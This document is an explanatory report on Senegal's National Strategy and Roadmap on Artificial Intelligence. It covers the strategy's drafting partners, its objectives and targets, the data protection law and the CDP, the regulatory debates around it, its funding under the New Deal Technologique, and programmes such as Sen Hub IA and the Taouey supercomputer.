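# Senegal's National Strategy and Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence

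## How the strategy was written and what it promises

Senegal's National Strategy and Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence is a government plan for the years up to 2028. The Ministry of Communication, Telecommunications and Digital Economy, as it was then called, published the plan in 2023, under President Macky Sall. European development agencies helped the ministry prepare it. The plan covers training, research, start-ups, data, regional cooperation and regulation. French-language sources often shorten its title to SNIA or SDIA.

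A national AI strategy is a statement of policy, not a law. It lists what a government wants from the technology and which projects it plans to start, and ministries, universities and donors can then direct their budgets towards these goals and projects. *Revue documentaire sur les cadres politiques, juridiques et éthiques de l'intelligence artificielle* (Fofana, Niang et al., 2024), a review for the Senegalese research institute IPAR, distinguishes a country's policy framework, which consists of its strategies and public-policy instruments, from its legal framework, which consists of the laws and regulations in force. A company therefore breaks no rule by ignoring the strategy, and a public body that the strategy announces has no legal powers until a separate law or decree creates it.

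It is unclear whether the government formally adopted the strategy. The fullest summary in English is *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that Senegal's own contact point added in April 2026. It lists the digital ministry as publisher and 2023 as the year, but gives no decree, cabinet decision or date of signature. Fofana and colleagues also write that Senegal drew up and published the strategy, while a page later they use "adopted" for the national cybersecurity strategy, though this may only be a difference in wording. The evidence supports saying that the digital ministry published the strategy in 2023, but neither source cites a document showing that the government adopted it.

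Sources also differ on the strategy's dates. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Senegal*, a list in the same database, gives 2024 as the start year. Both dates can be right, since the first costed actions in the roadmap are for 2024 and 2025, but the OECD does not explain the difference. Senegal's own paper for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), *Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (2026), gives the dates as 2023 to 2028.

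The ministry wrote the strategy to serve the Plan Sénégal Émergent (PSE), the national development plan of Sall's government. Officials treated the PSE as the single reference for all public policy. It had three axes: inclusive growth, human development and good governance. A national digital strategy for 2016 to 2025 sat under the PSE, and the government updated it in 2019 after slow progress. Fofana and colleagues find only implicit references to AI in that document, in plans for training modules on big data, cloud computing and connected devices. The AI strategy filled this gap, but within months of its publication, the government that took office in April 2024 replaced the PSE with its own plan, Senegal 2050.

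### The drafting and its partners

Work on the strategy began before 2023. When research institutes in Dakar launched the Initiative for the Development of Artificial Intelligence (IDIA), a project on responsible AI in French-speaking Africa, ActuIA reported that the ministry had already started on a national strategy and would involve all stakeholders. The launch took place in December, most likely in 2021 or 2022. A larger programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D), supported IDIA. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the Swedish aid agency Sida started AI4D in December 2020 with 20 million Canadian dollars over four years, according to IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*.

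It is unclear how much AI4D contributed to the strategy. ActuIA's article mentions AI4D's support for "this project" directly after a sentence about the ministry's plans, but the project is almost certainly IDIA rather than the strategy. In *IDIA (Initiative pour le Développement de l'Intelligence Artificielle)*, Niyel, a Dakar advocacy firm whose job was to help IDIA's researchers influence policy, lists a contribution to the government's strategy process among the early successes but does not describe it. A British government review, FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), credits AI4D grantees with helping to draft Senegal's strategy, but places this work in the year to April 2025, when the strategy was already public.

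Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a computer scientist who directs an AI4D-funded laboratory in Dakar, supported the design of Senegal's AI and data strategies, according to a biography on the website of China's Fudan University, *Seydina Moussa Ndiaye* (2026). All this evidence makes it likely that people in the AI4D network advised the ministry, but it does not show that AI4D paid for the drafting.

The main work on the strategy took place in 2023. On 12 July the ministry held a workshop on AI in Dakar for "actors in the digital ecosystem" to agree on a roadmap. It was supported by GIZ, the German agency for international cooperation; Expertise France, the French technical cooperation agency; and the D4D Hub, a European platform for digital development work (BMZ Digital.Global, *Workshop AI Capacity Building*, 2023). The organisers presented it as a first awareness workshop, so participants probably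 spent part of the day learning about AI as well as settling priorities.

The ministry had a draft by mid-September. Aissatou Jeanne Ndiaye, its director of information technologies, discussed it during the Rentrée Numérique, an annual industry event held on 12 and 13 September, according to the International Trade Centre's *Rentrée Numérique 2023*. She told SenePlus in *L'IA est un monde ou on n'est pas obligé d'être un pays* that the state had drawn up the strategy with the whole ecosystem and would add the event's recommendations. The ministry still had to present the draft back to the people it had consulted, who might name other priorities. If the OECD's year is right, the final text dates from the last months of 2023.

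She also explained why the ministry wanted a strategy. She conceded that the state had not been a pioneer in AI. Other people already had ideas and initiatives but were working separately. In her view, Senegal had the skills, young people and data but lacked collaboration and money.

Expertise France's role is the best documented among the European agencies. Mathieu Bécue, who handles innovation and the digital economy at the French embassy, said in an interview in Socialnetlink's *Le Sénégal trace sa voie vers un futur numérique avec l'IA* (2025) that the agency was heavily involved in drawing up the strategy. In a project note, the Paris Peace Forum's *Stratégie Nationale IA du Sénégal* (2025), Expertise France similarly describes its work as support for developing the strategy and putting it into operation. Both statements come from the French side, and neither identifies a chapter or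 study that the agency produced.

The only evidence of a role for Enabel, the Belgian development agency, is a file name. Fofana and colleagues cite a copy of the strategy on AI4D's website whose file name begins "Enabel_Strategie IA Senegal_V1" and ends with the extension of the page-layout program InDesign. Enabel may well have commissioned or handled the layout, but the file name doesn't show whether it wrote any of the text.

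GIZ supported the AI roadmap in July 2023, but there is no record that it did so through FAIR Forward, its programme on artificial intelligence in Africa and Asia, which is often mentioned in connection with the strategy. The notice of the July workshop names GIZ and its partners but not FAIR Forward. For GIZ's help with the separate data strategy, BMZ Digital.Global's *Recap* names a different GIZ programme, the Data Economy Initiative. GIZ and Expertise France continued to work together in Senegal on a later joint project, in which GIZ runs the parts on governance and inclusion and Expertise France runs the part on innovation (GIZ, 2025).

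### The vision and the four objectives

The strategy's vision, which Fofana and colleagues quote in French, is ethical and trustworthy AI by 2028. AI is meant to be a catalyst for the PSE, youth employment, economic performance, change in the public sector, and Senegal's sovereignty and attractiveness. That is a lot to expect of one technology in five years. The strategy divides the work into four objectives.

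The first is called *L'IA catalyseur du PSE*, or AI as a catalyst for the PSE. AI is meant to drive the digital economy and, through it, national development. In September 2023, Aissatou Jeanne Ndiaye described the practical steps as training decision-makers, making people aware of what the technology can do, and then applying it in priority sectors. The ministry had provisionally chosen agriculture, spatial data and urban mobility as those sectors. Ndiaye added that work on mobility would need the interest and backing of the transport ministry, which suggests the plan depended partly on officials outside the digital ministry.

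*IA for Good* means that Senegal should use AI first to improve living conditions and advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030. It is the only objective that sets an order of priority. Fofana and colleagues cite two of the strategy's examples: XAIL, a Senegalese start-up with a system for detecting brain cancer early from X-ray images, and Djehuty, a mobile application that teaches children handwriting. Such projects could serve both of the first two objectives. A project that earned export revenue but did little for poor households would serve only the first, and neither summary of the strategy contains a rule for choosing between the two kinds of project.

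The third objective, *Ubuntu sur l'IA et Sénégal exemplaire* (Ubuntu on AI and an exemplary Senegal), is solidarity between West African countries, with Senegal setting an example and driving a regional technology partnership. Ubuntu is an ethical idea from southern Africa, roughly that a person is a person through other people. The last objective, *L'IA en toute confiance* (AI in full confidence), is that people should be able to trust AI systems.

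These aims respond to weaknesses the strategy identifies. According to the OECD's summary, it describes Senegal's AI scene as dynamic but fragmented, with no national framework and no structure in which researchers, entrepreneurs, investors and public authorities can work together. Most of the relevant legislation is more than ten years old and has gaps. The strategy also criticises this legislation for protecting too much and encouraging innovation too little, which is in slight tension with the promise of trust. It warns that AI could widen the divide between urban and rural areas without corrective action. The strengths it lists are the country's science and mathematics education and its lively digital sector.

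### The orientations, actions and targets

The ministry grouped its actions under strategic orientations, the main lines of work that follow from the objectives. The two main sources give different totals. The OECD counts six orientations and 52 actions, while Fofana and colleagues count four orientations and 56 priority actions.

| OECD's list | Fofana and colleagues' list | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
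| Capital humain | Capital humain | Education and training |
| From Lab to Market | L'IA from lab to market | Turning research into products and services |
| Cluster Sénégal IA | No separate entry | A national grouping of AI organisations |
| Hub IA régional Ouest Africain | Sénégal moteur du hub IA ouest africain | Senegal as the driving force of AI work in West Africa |
| L'IA est l'affaire de tous | L'IA en toute confiance, une affaire de tous | AI as everyone's business |
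| L'IA en toute confiance | The same joint entry | Rules and ethics that make AI trustworthy |

Regrouping probably explains the difference between six and four. The last title in the shorter list clearly combines two of the OECD's titles, and the cluster could fit inside the regional hub. The four extra actions are harder to explain. The two summaries may be based on different versions of the strategy, since the file that Fofana and colleagues cite is marked "V1" and the ministry was still expecting amendments in September 2023. But neither source mentions a revision, so this report keeps both counts.

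Neither source assigns its example actions to particular orientations, though most are easy to place by subject. The strategy's clearest numerical target is in human capital, where it aims to train about 90,000 Senegalese in data science and AI by 2028, or some 18,000 a year over the five years from 2024. The target covers every professional level from decision-makers to students. It is a weaker commitment than it looks because the OECD's summary sets no minimum course length, so a short briefing for senior officials and a master's degree might both count.

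The ministry also planned a national institute for AI research and training. The OECD's summary doesn't give the institute's site, size, opening date or list of subjects. Fofana and colleagues instead mention an AI campus and a university chair in "artificial intelligence and digital sovereignty" that several universities would share. The campus and the institute may be the same project.

The English title "From Lab to Market" refers to technology transfer, in which companies and public services put research results to use. Bécue described it as the part of the strategy that prioritises the link between science and innovation. It would rely mainly on financial support. The ministry planned dedicated public funding for AI research and start-ups, and a special AI programme under the Startup Act, Senegal's law supporting young innovative companies.

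The cluster was meant to address the fragmentation described in the diagnosis. In industrial policy, a cluster is a standing group of companies, laboratories and public bodies in one field that share contacts, equipment or projects. *Cluster Sénégal IA* was to exist by the end of 2025, the other firm date in the strategy. Unlike the training target, this one is easy to check, because it depends only on whether the cluster existed by then.

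The regional orientation aims for a West African AI hub driven by Senegal. It is the vaguest of the six in the two summaries, which give no number, date or named partner country for it. There is at least a commercial reason for it. In its data strategy of the same year, the government argued that common legislation across the region would let data cross borders more easily and give companies larger markets.

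*L'IA est l'affaire de tous* ("AI is everyone's business") responds to a concern that the benefits of AI might stay in the cities or with people who are comfortable in French. Aissatou Jeanne Ndiaye saw language as a problem that AI could solve, because Senegalese people work in languages that are not their mother tongues, and she wanted translation tools that would let the state include everyone. The actions under the orientation on trust include a guide to AI regulation that draws on national, African and international standards. The ministry also envisaged a governance body, a national ethics committee and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

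A roadmap puts the priority actions in order, in successive waves. The first had a budget for 2024 and 2025.

### The National Data Strategy

The ministry prepared a National Data Strategy, separate from its AI strategy, in the same year. ITWeb Africa's *Senegal teams up with Smart Africa to draw digital roadmap* (2023) reported that the process started in March 2023 with a two-day workshop, which the ministry ran with GIZ and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments for digital policy. Data-Pop Alliance, a non-profit group that works on data and development, states in *Development of Senegal's National Data Strategy* that it led the drafting under the ministry's authority. The French, German and Senegalese accounts of the AI strategy do not name a lead drafter.

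Like the AI strategy, the data strategy summarised in the Government of Senegal's *Résumé de la Stratégie Nationale des Données du Sénégal* runs to 2028 and is tied to the PSE. It aims to make data a driver of growth, inclusion, innovation and international openness. Its 59 measures fall under four orientations: 8 on regulation, 9 on infrastructure, 25 on the use of data in sectors such as farming, health and education, and 17 on skills. Under one of the regulatory measures, the digital ministry is to draw up a national AI strategy. Another is to ensure that data rules favour AI, with an ethics or monitoring committee for its applications. On paper, the AI strategy was therefore part of the data strategy, although the ministry had begun work on it earlier. The government wants to carry out the two together, according to IDRC's *AI Living Lab for Innovative and Viable Ethical Policies and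 Systems*.

The two plans overlap most visibly in the data lake. A data lake is a large shared store that keeps data as they arrive, without first cleaning and arranging them for a known purpose, as is done for a data warehouse. The AI strategy plans a lake of public and private data, organised by sector, so that a developer working on crop forecasts, for example, could find the agricultural data in one place.

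The data strategy describes a more concrete version of the data store. It leaves open whether this should be a data lake or a data warehouse, but makes Sénégal Numérique SA, the state's digital company, responsible for building it in the national data centre, with a separate cloud space for each sector. The listed partners include the national statistics agency and Sonatel, the country's main telephone operator. Sonatel's inclusion shows that the planners were also thinking of company data, but the measure does not oblige any company to hand over its data.

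## Who is to govern AI, and under which rules

The strategy gives the lead to the digital ministry, which the OECD lists as the responsible organisation. The companion data strategy also makes the ministry responsible for making the rules on data favourable to AI, according to a copy of its summary on Vie-publique.sn, *Stratégie Nationale des Données*. Senegal's data protection authority, the Commission de protection des données personnelles (CDP), is only one of several partners on this measure, alongside the state's information-security directorate, the digital sector and foreign donors. The same ministry would therefore promote the AI industry and write many of its rules. Many governments work this way, but it makes the independence of any other body more important.

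The strategy plans an AI governance body and a national ethics committee. The OECD's summary does not specify the powers or membership of either, so the governance body could be a regulator that inspects companies or a committee of civil servants that meets occasionally.

Neither of the two planned bodies seems to exist at the end of 2026. On 15 October Abdoulaye Tine, the spokesman for the presidency, asked at a business meeting in Dakar whether Senegal should set up a cross-disciplinary commission on AI, according to allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The commission would deal with security threats, cyberattacks, personal data and ethics, which is close to what the two bodies are meant to do. Tine might have overlooked a dormant committee, but he is unlikely to have asked if a working one already existed.

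### The planned tools

The strategy calls for flexible and balanced rules that fit Senegal's values and agree with regional and international texts. It lists four tools for this.

A trial in a regulatory sandbox typically has a set group of users and an end date. The regulator can relax only the rules under its own authority. The CDP could perhaps speed up its own procedures for a company in a sandbox, but suspending a right that parliament has given to patients or customers would need a new law.

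The strategy reserves impact assessments for high-risk systems. An impact assessment is a written study, done before a system goes into use, of whom it could harm, how badly, and what would reduce the risk. Which systems are assessed therefore depends on the definition of "high-risk", which the OECD's summary doesn't give. A bank's credit scoring and a school's marking software might both count under a broad definition but not under a narrow one.

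The OECD also mentions "compliance nomenclatures" without explaining the term. It most likely means a standard list of AI system categories with the requirements for each, so that companies can look up what they have to do. If so, the ministry would need to write it early, because without such a list nobody can tell which systems require an impact assessment.

The guide to AI regulation, one of the roadmap's early actions, is the easiest of the four to produce because the ministry could publish it without parliament's approval. A guide issued that way could explain a company's existing duties but not add to them.

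### The law already in force

For now, companies have to work from older laws. In 2008 Senegal adopted a package of digital laws on the information society, personal data, electronic transactions, cybercrime and copyright. None is specifically about AI, but Fofana and colleagues point out that they can still apply to AI systems. They sometimes fit AI poorly; the copyright law, for example, assumes a human author and leaves open who owns a picture that an AI system made almost on its own.

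The most important of these laws for AI is law 2008-12 of 25 January 2008 on personal data. Personal data are any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, for instance by a file number or a physical trait. The law covers the collection, storage, transmission and use of such data by individuals, companies and the state, including for defence and policing. It also applies to foreign organisations that process data with equipment in Senegal, unless the data are only passing through the country. Purely private or household use is exempt.

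An organisation has to complete a formality with the CDP before it processes personal data. There are three kinds:

- **Declaration:** the organisation describes the processing to the CDP and receives a receipt.
- **Authorisation:** the organisation has to wait for the CDP's approval.
- **Opinion:** the CDP gives its view on a plan. In data laws on the French model, this usually concerns processing by the state.

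After that, the organisation must handle the data fairly, confidentially and transparently. People have the right to see the data held about them and to have it corrected or deleted.

The CDP has eleven members, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Senegal*. The commission describes itself in its *Avis trimestriel N°03-2025* (2025) as an independent administrative authority that checks whether organisations collect and process data legally and keep them secure.

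Between July and September 2026, the CDP handled 139 declarations and 75 requests for authorisation, according to allAfrica's *Données personnelles au pays* (2026). It issued 135 receipts and 75 authorisations and rejected four files. If these counts are exact, all four rejected files were declarations, so the CDP does not accept declarations automatically.

One of the four was a video surveillance system with facial recognition at an Auchan supermarket in Dakar, which shows that the 2008 law can already stop an AI product. The CDP has also begun to address AI directly. Bassene (2026) reports in *Protection des données* that it warned the public in November 2026 about fraud with cloned voices and deepfakes. The CDP is the closest Senegal has to an AI regulator, but it has authority only where personal data are involved.

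Senegal has been working on a replacement for the 2008 law for at least six years. Socialnetlink's *Ce que vous devez savoir sur avant projet de loi* (2020) describes a thorough reform that the CDP had pushed for. Fofana and colleagues reported in July 2024 that the revision had begun. According to Cherry's *Legal updates surrounding Senegal's New Deal Technologique (NDT) Horizon 2034*, the government unveiled a draft in January 2026 as part of its new digital strategy, and in June the Council of Ministers again called stronger data protection urgent. The draft was still being developed then, and the CDP was still applying the 2008 law in the third quarter.

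The draft also seems to move away from the looser rules the AI strategy called for, since Cherry expects the reform to add protection against identity theft and some uses of sensitive data.

### An example: a start-up that reads brain scans

Suppose a small company in Dakar, much like the start-up XAIL, has a system that marks possible tumours on brain scans. The company wants several thousand old scans from a hospital to train the system, which it then plans to offer to the doctors there.

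The 2008 law applies if the company or anyone else can link a scan to a patient, for example through a file number after the names have been removed. Health data also count as sensitive data under Article 4, as DLA Piper notes. The company therefore has to file with the CDP before it starts, and for sensitive data it should prepare for an authorisation rather than a declaration. It must be open about what it does with the scans and keep them confidential. It also needs a way to answer patients who want to see, correct or delete their data.

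Such a company might make the same mistakes the CDP found at three firms it inspected in the summer of 2026. According to allAfrica, the recurring faults included having no formal procedure for people's requests, setting no time limit for keeping data on former staff and job applicants, and processing data without declaring it.

Storage is another problem, because a start-up of this size would probably rent computing power abroad. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed a bill on digital security. According to allAfrica's *Sécurité numérique* (2026), the bill provides for data to be stored in Senegal by state facilities and approved private providers. Exceptions allow some data to be hosted or processed abroad, since the country still depends on foreign technology. The company would have to find out whether its scans qualify for an exception.

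The data law is meant to protect privacy and leaves the medical questions open, so the company could comply with every article and still sell a system that misses one tumour in three. Fofana and colleagues say that diagnosis belongs to the doctor alone and that an AI system may only assist, but a doctor may find it hard to overrule a system that is supposed to be more reliable than people. If both miss a tumour, a court would have to divide the blame between doctor, hospital and developer without guidance from the data law. A patient can ask the company to delete a scan, but the system may already have learned from it, a situation that the drafters of the 2008 law are unlikely to have foreseen.

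The strategy's tools would fill some of these gaps. An impact assessment could make the company measure its error rate on Senegalese patients and explain how doctors will check the results. In a sandbox, the company could test the system in one hospital while doctors continued to read every scan. The classification and the guide would mostly save the company time and legal fees. None of these four tools would settle who pays for a missed tumour, because that takes legislation or a court ruling.

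### Too protective or not firm enough

According to the strategy, existing law is too protective and takes too little account of ethical principles specific to AI. The OECD's summary doesn't specify which provisions are considered too protective. The most likely one is the requirement to go to the CDP in advance, which is a far greater burden, relative to size, for a three-person start-up than for a bank.

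The CDP's figures give this argument only limited support. The CDP rejected 4 of 214 files in the third quarter of 2026, or just under 2%, and it approved projects as varied as mobile-money transfers and vehicle cameras that send data abroad. Outright refusal is therefore unlikely to be the start-up's main problem. Delay might be, but the published figures don't include waiting times or companies that gave up before filing.

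Digital-rights advocates want firmer rules. *Une nécessité de garantir la régulation de l'IA*, an opinion piece in SenePlus, is by one of seven experts who drafted recommendations for Senegal with Jonction, a Senegalese digital-rights organisation. It calls for an authority that can investigate and punish, which could be an existing one if its membership were inclusive. It also calls for clear liability for developers, suppliers and users of AI systems, redress for people whose rights have been violated, and regular independent audits of AI systems with published results.

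The author's reasons are mostly about power. A few foreign technology companies control the data and algorithms that shape public debate, and Senegal uses their products with little influence over the rules. The piece cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. In SenePlus' *Intelligence artificielle, quelle stratégie pour le Sénégal ?* (2025), Emmanuel Diokh, a lawyer specialising in digital matters, gives a local example, a deepfake of the deputy Guy M. Sagna in Mecca that fooled even journalists. Diokh wants urgent regulation but also wants the state to encourage research and local skills, so he does not really oppose the ministry.

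In the brain-scan example, the advocates have the stronger case about what happens once the system is in use. Clear liability would protect patients and might also help the company, since a hospital is more likely to buy a system if it knows who will pay for mistakes. Public audits are harder to judge. They would catch a system that performs badly on local patients, but a small company might not be able to afford them every year.

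The strategy's complaint makes most sense for the period before a company may use data, while the advocates worry mainly about what a finished system does to people. Much of the dispute disappears once these two stages are separated, because Senegal could make filing quicker and liability stricter at the same time. A real conflict could arise in the sandbox. Shortening the CDP's deadlines for the start-up would bother few people, but letting the start-up use scans without telling patients would remove the protection that the advocates want to strengthen.

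Officials responsible for data protection reject the idea that it holds back innovation. Ousmane Thiongane, the CDP's president, called data protection a condition for successful digital transformation and argued that a digital economy without trust cannot last, according to allAfrica's *La confiance des citoyens, condition de la transformation numérique, selon un officiel* (2026). On the same day, Abdoulaye Tall, who chairs the National Assembly's law committee, called for more resources for Africa's data protection authorities, according to allAfrica's *Un parlementaire sénégalais plaide pour le renforcement des moyens des autorités* (2026).

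### New rules and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The binding provisions on AI that Senegal adopted in 2026 are in laws about other subjects. Law 2026-09, published by Vie-publique.sn (2026), creates a media regulator, the Conseil national de régulation des médias, and makes it responsible for the transparency of AI-generated content. The digital security law provides for technical standards on the use of AI. Bassene reports in *Sécurité numérique* that Colonel Aly Mime, who heads the state's information-security directorate, presented the law as a move away from mere recommendations. However, its AI provision will have little effect until someone writes the standards. While the bill was in parliament, deputies asked what sanctions it carried and what safeguards applied when foreign companies held sensitive data, according to the Assemblée nationale du Sénégal's report (2026).

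The other initiatives are not binding. Senegal, Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea and Mali have adopted joint guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible AI. AI4D's *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework* describes seven principles, including transparency, human rights and digital sovereignty, and five areas of work: data governance, inclusion, training, local innovation and regional cooperation. Researchers, technical experts and senior officials from the six digital ministries wrote the guidelines, and the advocacy firm Niyel ran the process with Canadian and British support.

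Senegal submitted the *Guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence in French-speaking Africa* (ITU, 2026) to the ITU in August 2026. The abstract calls them both a reference framework and a "common regulatory framework". The first description is more accurate, because the guidelines can guide a government drafting a law, but a company that disregards them faces no penalty until such a law exists.

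Niyel also organised a regional workshop on AI regulation at the National Assembly in Dakar from 16 to 18 September 2026. allAfrica's *Des parlementaires africains réfléchissent à la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists members of parliament from Senegal, Benin and Burkina Faso as participants, and Koussa's *Atelier régional sur l'IA* (2026) adds Côte d'Ivoire. They were to compare their national laws with regional frameworks, look for gaps and draft recommendations. Aliou Sène, who chairs the Senegalese parliament's committee on communication and digital affairs, told them: "We must understand before legislating." He was still treating an AI law as a future task three years after the strategy came out.

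The latest proposal is for a national framework on AI at work that the state, employers and trade unions would write together. Mamadou Lamine Dianté, the minister for the civil service and labour, suggested it at an employers' workshop on 12 November 2026 and asked the participants to think about it. allAfrica's *Mamadou Lamine Dianté suggère un cadre d'anticipation et d'accompagnement de l'IA* (2026) reports that the framework would cover changes in occupations, training, workers' rights and help for companies and public offices, with dialogue between the three sides throughout. Even if they agree on a text, workers could not rely on it until a law, decree or collective agreement put it into effect.

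## Funding and implementation since 2023

The only known budget figure for the strategy covers its first two years. Fofana and colleagues give 6.7 billion for the priority actions of 2024 and 2025, without naming a currency. The amount must be in CFA francs (about 10.2 million euros), because 6.7 billion euros would be roughly four times what the government later estimated for its whole digital plan up to 2034.

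The figure is planned spending. Fofana and colleagues published it in July 2024, with three-quarters of the two-year period remaining. They don't mention a parliamentary vote or a treasury payment, and they don't divide the sum between the state and donors.

The amount is small for what the strategy promises. Spread evenly over the 56 actions that Fofana and colleagues count, it comes to about 120 million francs, or 182,000 euros, per action. With the OECD's count of 52 actions, the average is 196,000 euros. Either average is plenty for a guide to AI regulation but very little for a campus. The real amounts would vary, since some actions were to start only after 2025.

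### The New Deal Technologique

Three months into the first budget year, a new government took office under President Bassirou Diomaye Faye. It replaced the PSE with Senegal 2050. Faye launched the accompanying digital strategy, the New Deal Technologique, on 24 February 2025, 14 months into the 24-month AI budget.

The New Deal has 12 programmes and 50 priority projects, to be carried out over ten years under four axes: digital sovereignty, online public services, the digital economy and African leadership. The Government of Senegal's *New Deal Technologique* (2025), a brochure, puts the cost at 1,105 billion francs, or about 1.7 billion euros. Of this, 800 billion is planned within Senegal 2050, 150 billion is expected from private sources and 155 billion has no source yet. The AI strategy's two-year budget equals 0.6% of the total.

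The shortfall may be larger than the brochure suggests. A February 2025 slide presentation (Government of Senegal, 2025) gave a slightly lower total, 1,097 billion francs, and a gap of 147 billion, but the gaps it lists for individual programmes add up to 317 billion. The difference comes mainly from the programme for digital tools in sectors such as health, education and farming, which lacks 210 billion francs in the detailed list. The summary appears to count that money as already provided by the state. Many of the practical uses of AI that the government discusses are in these sectors.

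AI is one of the New Deal's sixteen strategic orientations. The brochure lists four AI tasks: a national regulatory and ethical framework, support for taking AI solutions to market, computing infrastructure, and a bigger role for Senegal in global AI governance. The second task has the same English title as in the 2023 strategy, "From Lab to Market", so the ministry evidently reused parts of the older text.

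The brochure also has no target for the number of people trained in AI and does not mention Cluster Sénégal IA. Its closest target is 100,000 graduates in digital subjects, including AI, by 2034. The February slides gave a figure of 50,000.

Sources differ on whether the strategy is still in force. The slides list it (2023 to 2028) among the initiatives of "the previous government" and describe those initiatives as far from meeting their objectives. That was a harsh assessment of a plan little more than a year old, and the only detailed example in the slides is a different strategy. Senegal's contact point, however, added the strategy to the OECD's database in April 2026 as a current initiative, still tied to the PSE.

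In May 2025 Ismaïla Camara, an editorialist at Socialnetlink, called for an urgent revision that would base the strategy on the New Deal and serve the main sectors of Senegal 2050, so that ordinary people would adopt the technology. A year later, the OECD's entry still listed a replaced development plan as the strategy's first objective, which suggests that the ministry had not made this revision. Most likely, the government has absorbed the strategy's ideas into the New Deal without revising or formally withdrawing the document.

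### Sen Hub IA and the Taouey supercomputer

The best-documented work under the strategy is the French-funded Sen Hub IA. It grew out of discussions between the ministry and the French embassy, after the ministry had finished the text, about how France could support the first activities in the roadmap. Sen Hub IA started in May 2024, a month after the change of government, and is due to run until 2026 or 2027. Mathieu Bécue of the embassy described its plans in the May 2025 interview with Socialnetlink.

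| Activity | Planned scale | State in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer schools on data science and AI for university lecturers | More than 150 people | First session held in April 2025 |
| Certified courses for recent graduates | Nearly 200 people | Under way |
| Bursaries for graduates who build AI prototypes in companies or public offices | About 100 | Programme designed |
| Support and early funding for start-ups | About 20 companies | Still under discussion |
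| Catalogue of Senegal's AI and data science courses | Nationwide | Nearly ready |
| Shared translation data for French and Senegalese languages | Several languages, including Wolof, Pulaar and Serer | Data collection in preparation |

A year into the programme, training had begun, but support for companies was mostly still at the planning stage. This order makes some sense because a summer school, which needs a room and a few teachers, is easier to set up than a start-up fund, which needs rules, a manager and money that it may lose.

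Under the bursaries, a company or ministry with an idea for an AI service takes on a graduate, who builds a first version. The graduate gets work experience, and the employer can test the idea at little cost. This is close to what the strategy meant by "From Lab to Market", although France does not fund research projects under the programme.

The translation data resemble a small version of the strategy's data lake. A collection of matched sentences in French and Wolof, for example, could help developers build services for people who don't read French. Sen Hub IA planned to gather existing data from Senegalese organisations and collect more. AI Hub Sénégal, the association that carries out many of the programme's activities, was to open the collection to others and manage it at first.

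Bécue stressed that Senegalese AI organisations had proposed and approved every activity. This makes donors less likely to fund activities nobody wants, but it also means that the strategy's most visible results depend more on a foreign embassy and a young association than on the digital ministry.

France also supported the use of Taouey, Senegal's national supercomputer, which can run calculations too heavy for ordinary machines, such as climate simulations or the training of some AI models. Taouey is part of CINERI, the national computing infrastructure for higher education and research. Senegal already had the machine in 2023, but Fofana and colleagues report that the data strategy of that year still included plans to make it operational.

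The embassy and CINERI set up a project called Go Taouey to speed this up. Through the project, selected university teams in health and the environment began running research calculations. The project also let start-ups test their services on the machine and promoted it to other researchers. A company like the brain-scan start-up could use Taouey instead of renting computing power abroad, but it can't rely on a machine that is sometimes unavailable. In a May 2025 editorial, Camara still asked for a supercomputer that works "at all times". Bécue did not say how many teams or companies had used Taouey.

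### The training target and the cluster

Sen Hub IA's lecturers and graduates number about 350, or 0.4% of the strategy's target of 90,000 people trained by 2028. Adding all 100 bursary holders would raise the share to 0.5%, but some of them may already be counted among the graduates.

This comparison is slightly unfair because Sen Hub IA was never meant to reach the target alone. Universities and private schools also train people in data science, and each lecturer who attends a summer school may later teach hundreds of students. The programme was also in talks with 3FPT, Senegal's vocational training fund, about paying for more places. No published count combines all these people, so the country's overall progress is unknown. According to the OECD's entry, the strategy has not been evaluated.

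To meet its training target at an even pace, Senegal would have had to train 36,000 people in 2024 and 2025. If the whole budget of 6.7 billion francs had gone to training, it would have provided about 186,000 francs (284 euros) per person. That might pay for a short course but would not pay for a degree, so the ministry must have been counting on short courses, existing university budgets, or donors.

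A national programme that gave tens of thousands of schoolteachers a few days of instruction in digital tools, including a session on AI, might bring the total number of people trained close to 90,000 within a year or two. It is less clear whether these teachers should count, because the target is for training in data science and AI, and learning to run an online class is neither. There is a stronger case for counting teachers who can explain to pupils how a language model produces its answers and why some are wrong. The target is loose enough for the ministry to defend a generous count, but that count would be a poor measure of whether Senegal has more people able to build AI systems.

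The cluster had a deadline at the end of 2025. AI Hub Sénégal existed by then and is the obvious candidate. According to Bécue, it grew out of an earlier idea for a "House of Artificial Intelligence", which its founders reshaped. In May 2025 it brought together four organisations:

- Galsen AI, a community of AI practitioners
- the Senegalese Association for Artificial Intelligence
- the Institut des Algorithmes du Sénégal, which does research and training
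- Women in Machine Learning and Data Science, a network for women in the field

A fifth, the association of Senegalese computer science researchers, was about to join. The hub therefore partly addresses the fragmentation described in the strategy. It is better described as a first step towards the planned cluster, which was meant to bring researchers, entrepreneurs, investors and public authorities into one structure, because this list includes no investors or public authorities. Bécue himself said that the hub still had to prove itself and build close links with researchers.

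The government's later plans support this view. allAfrica's *Le pays 'déterminé' à développer ses capacités technologiques* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the digital ministry was still planning a national AI centre to bring researchers, innovators and start-ups together. The ministry would have had less reason to plan the centre if it believed that the cluster, which involved the same people, already existed.

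### The initiatives of 2026

The planned centre is part of Sénégal Digital Factory, the New Deal programme for turning ideas into products. This programme matters more for AI funding than anything in the 2023 strategy. The Government of Senegal estimated its budget in slides at 100 billion francs (about 152 million euros), of which 60 billion was to come from Senegal 2050 and 40 billion was missing. The money is for start-ups and small companies of all kinds, so AI will get only part of it.

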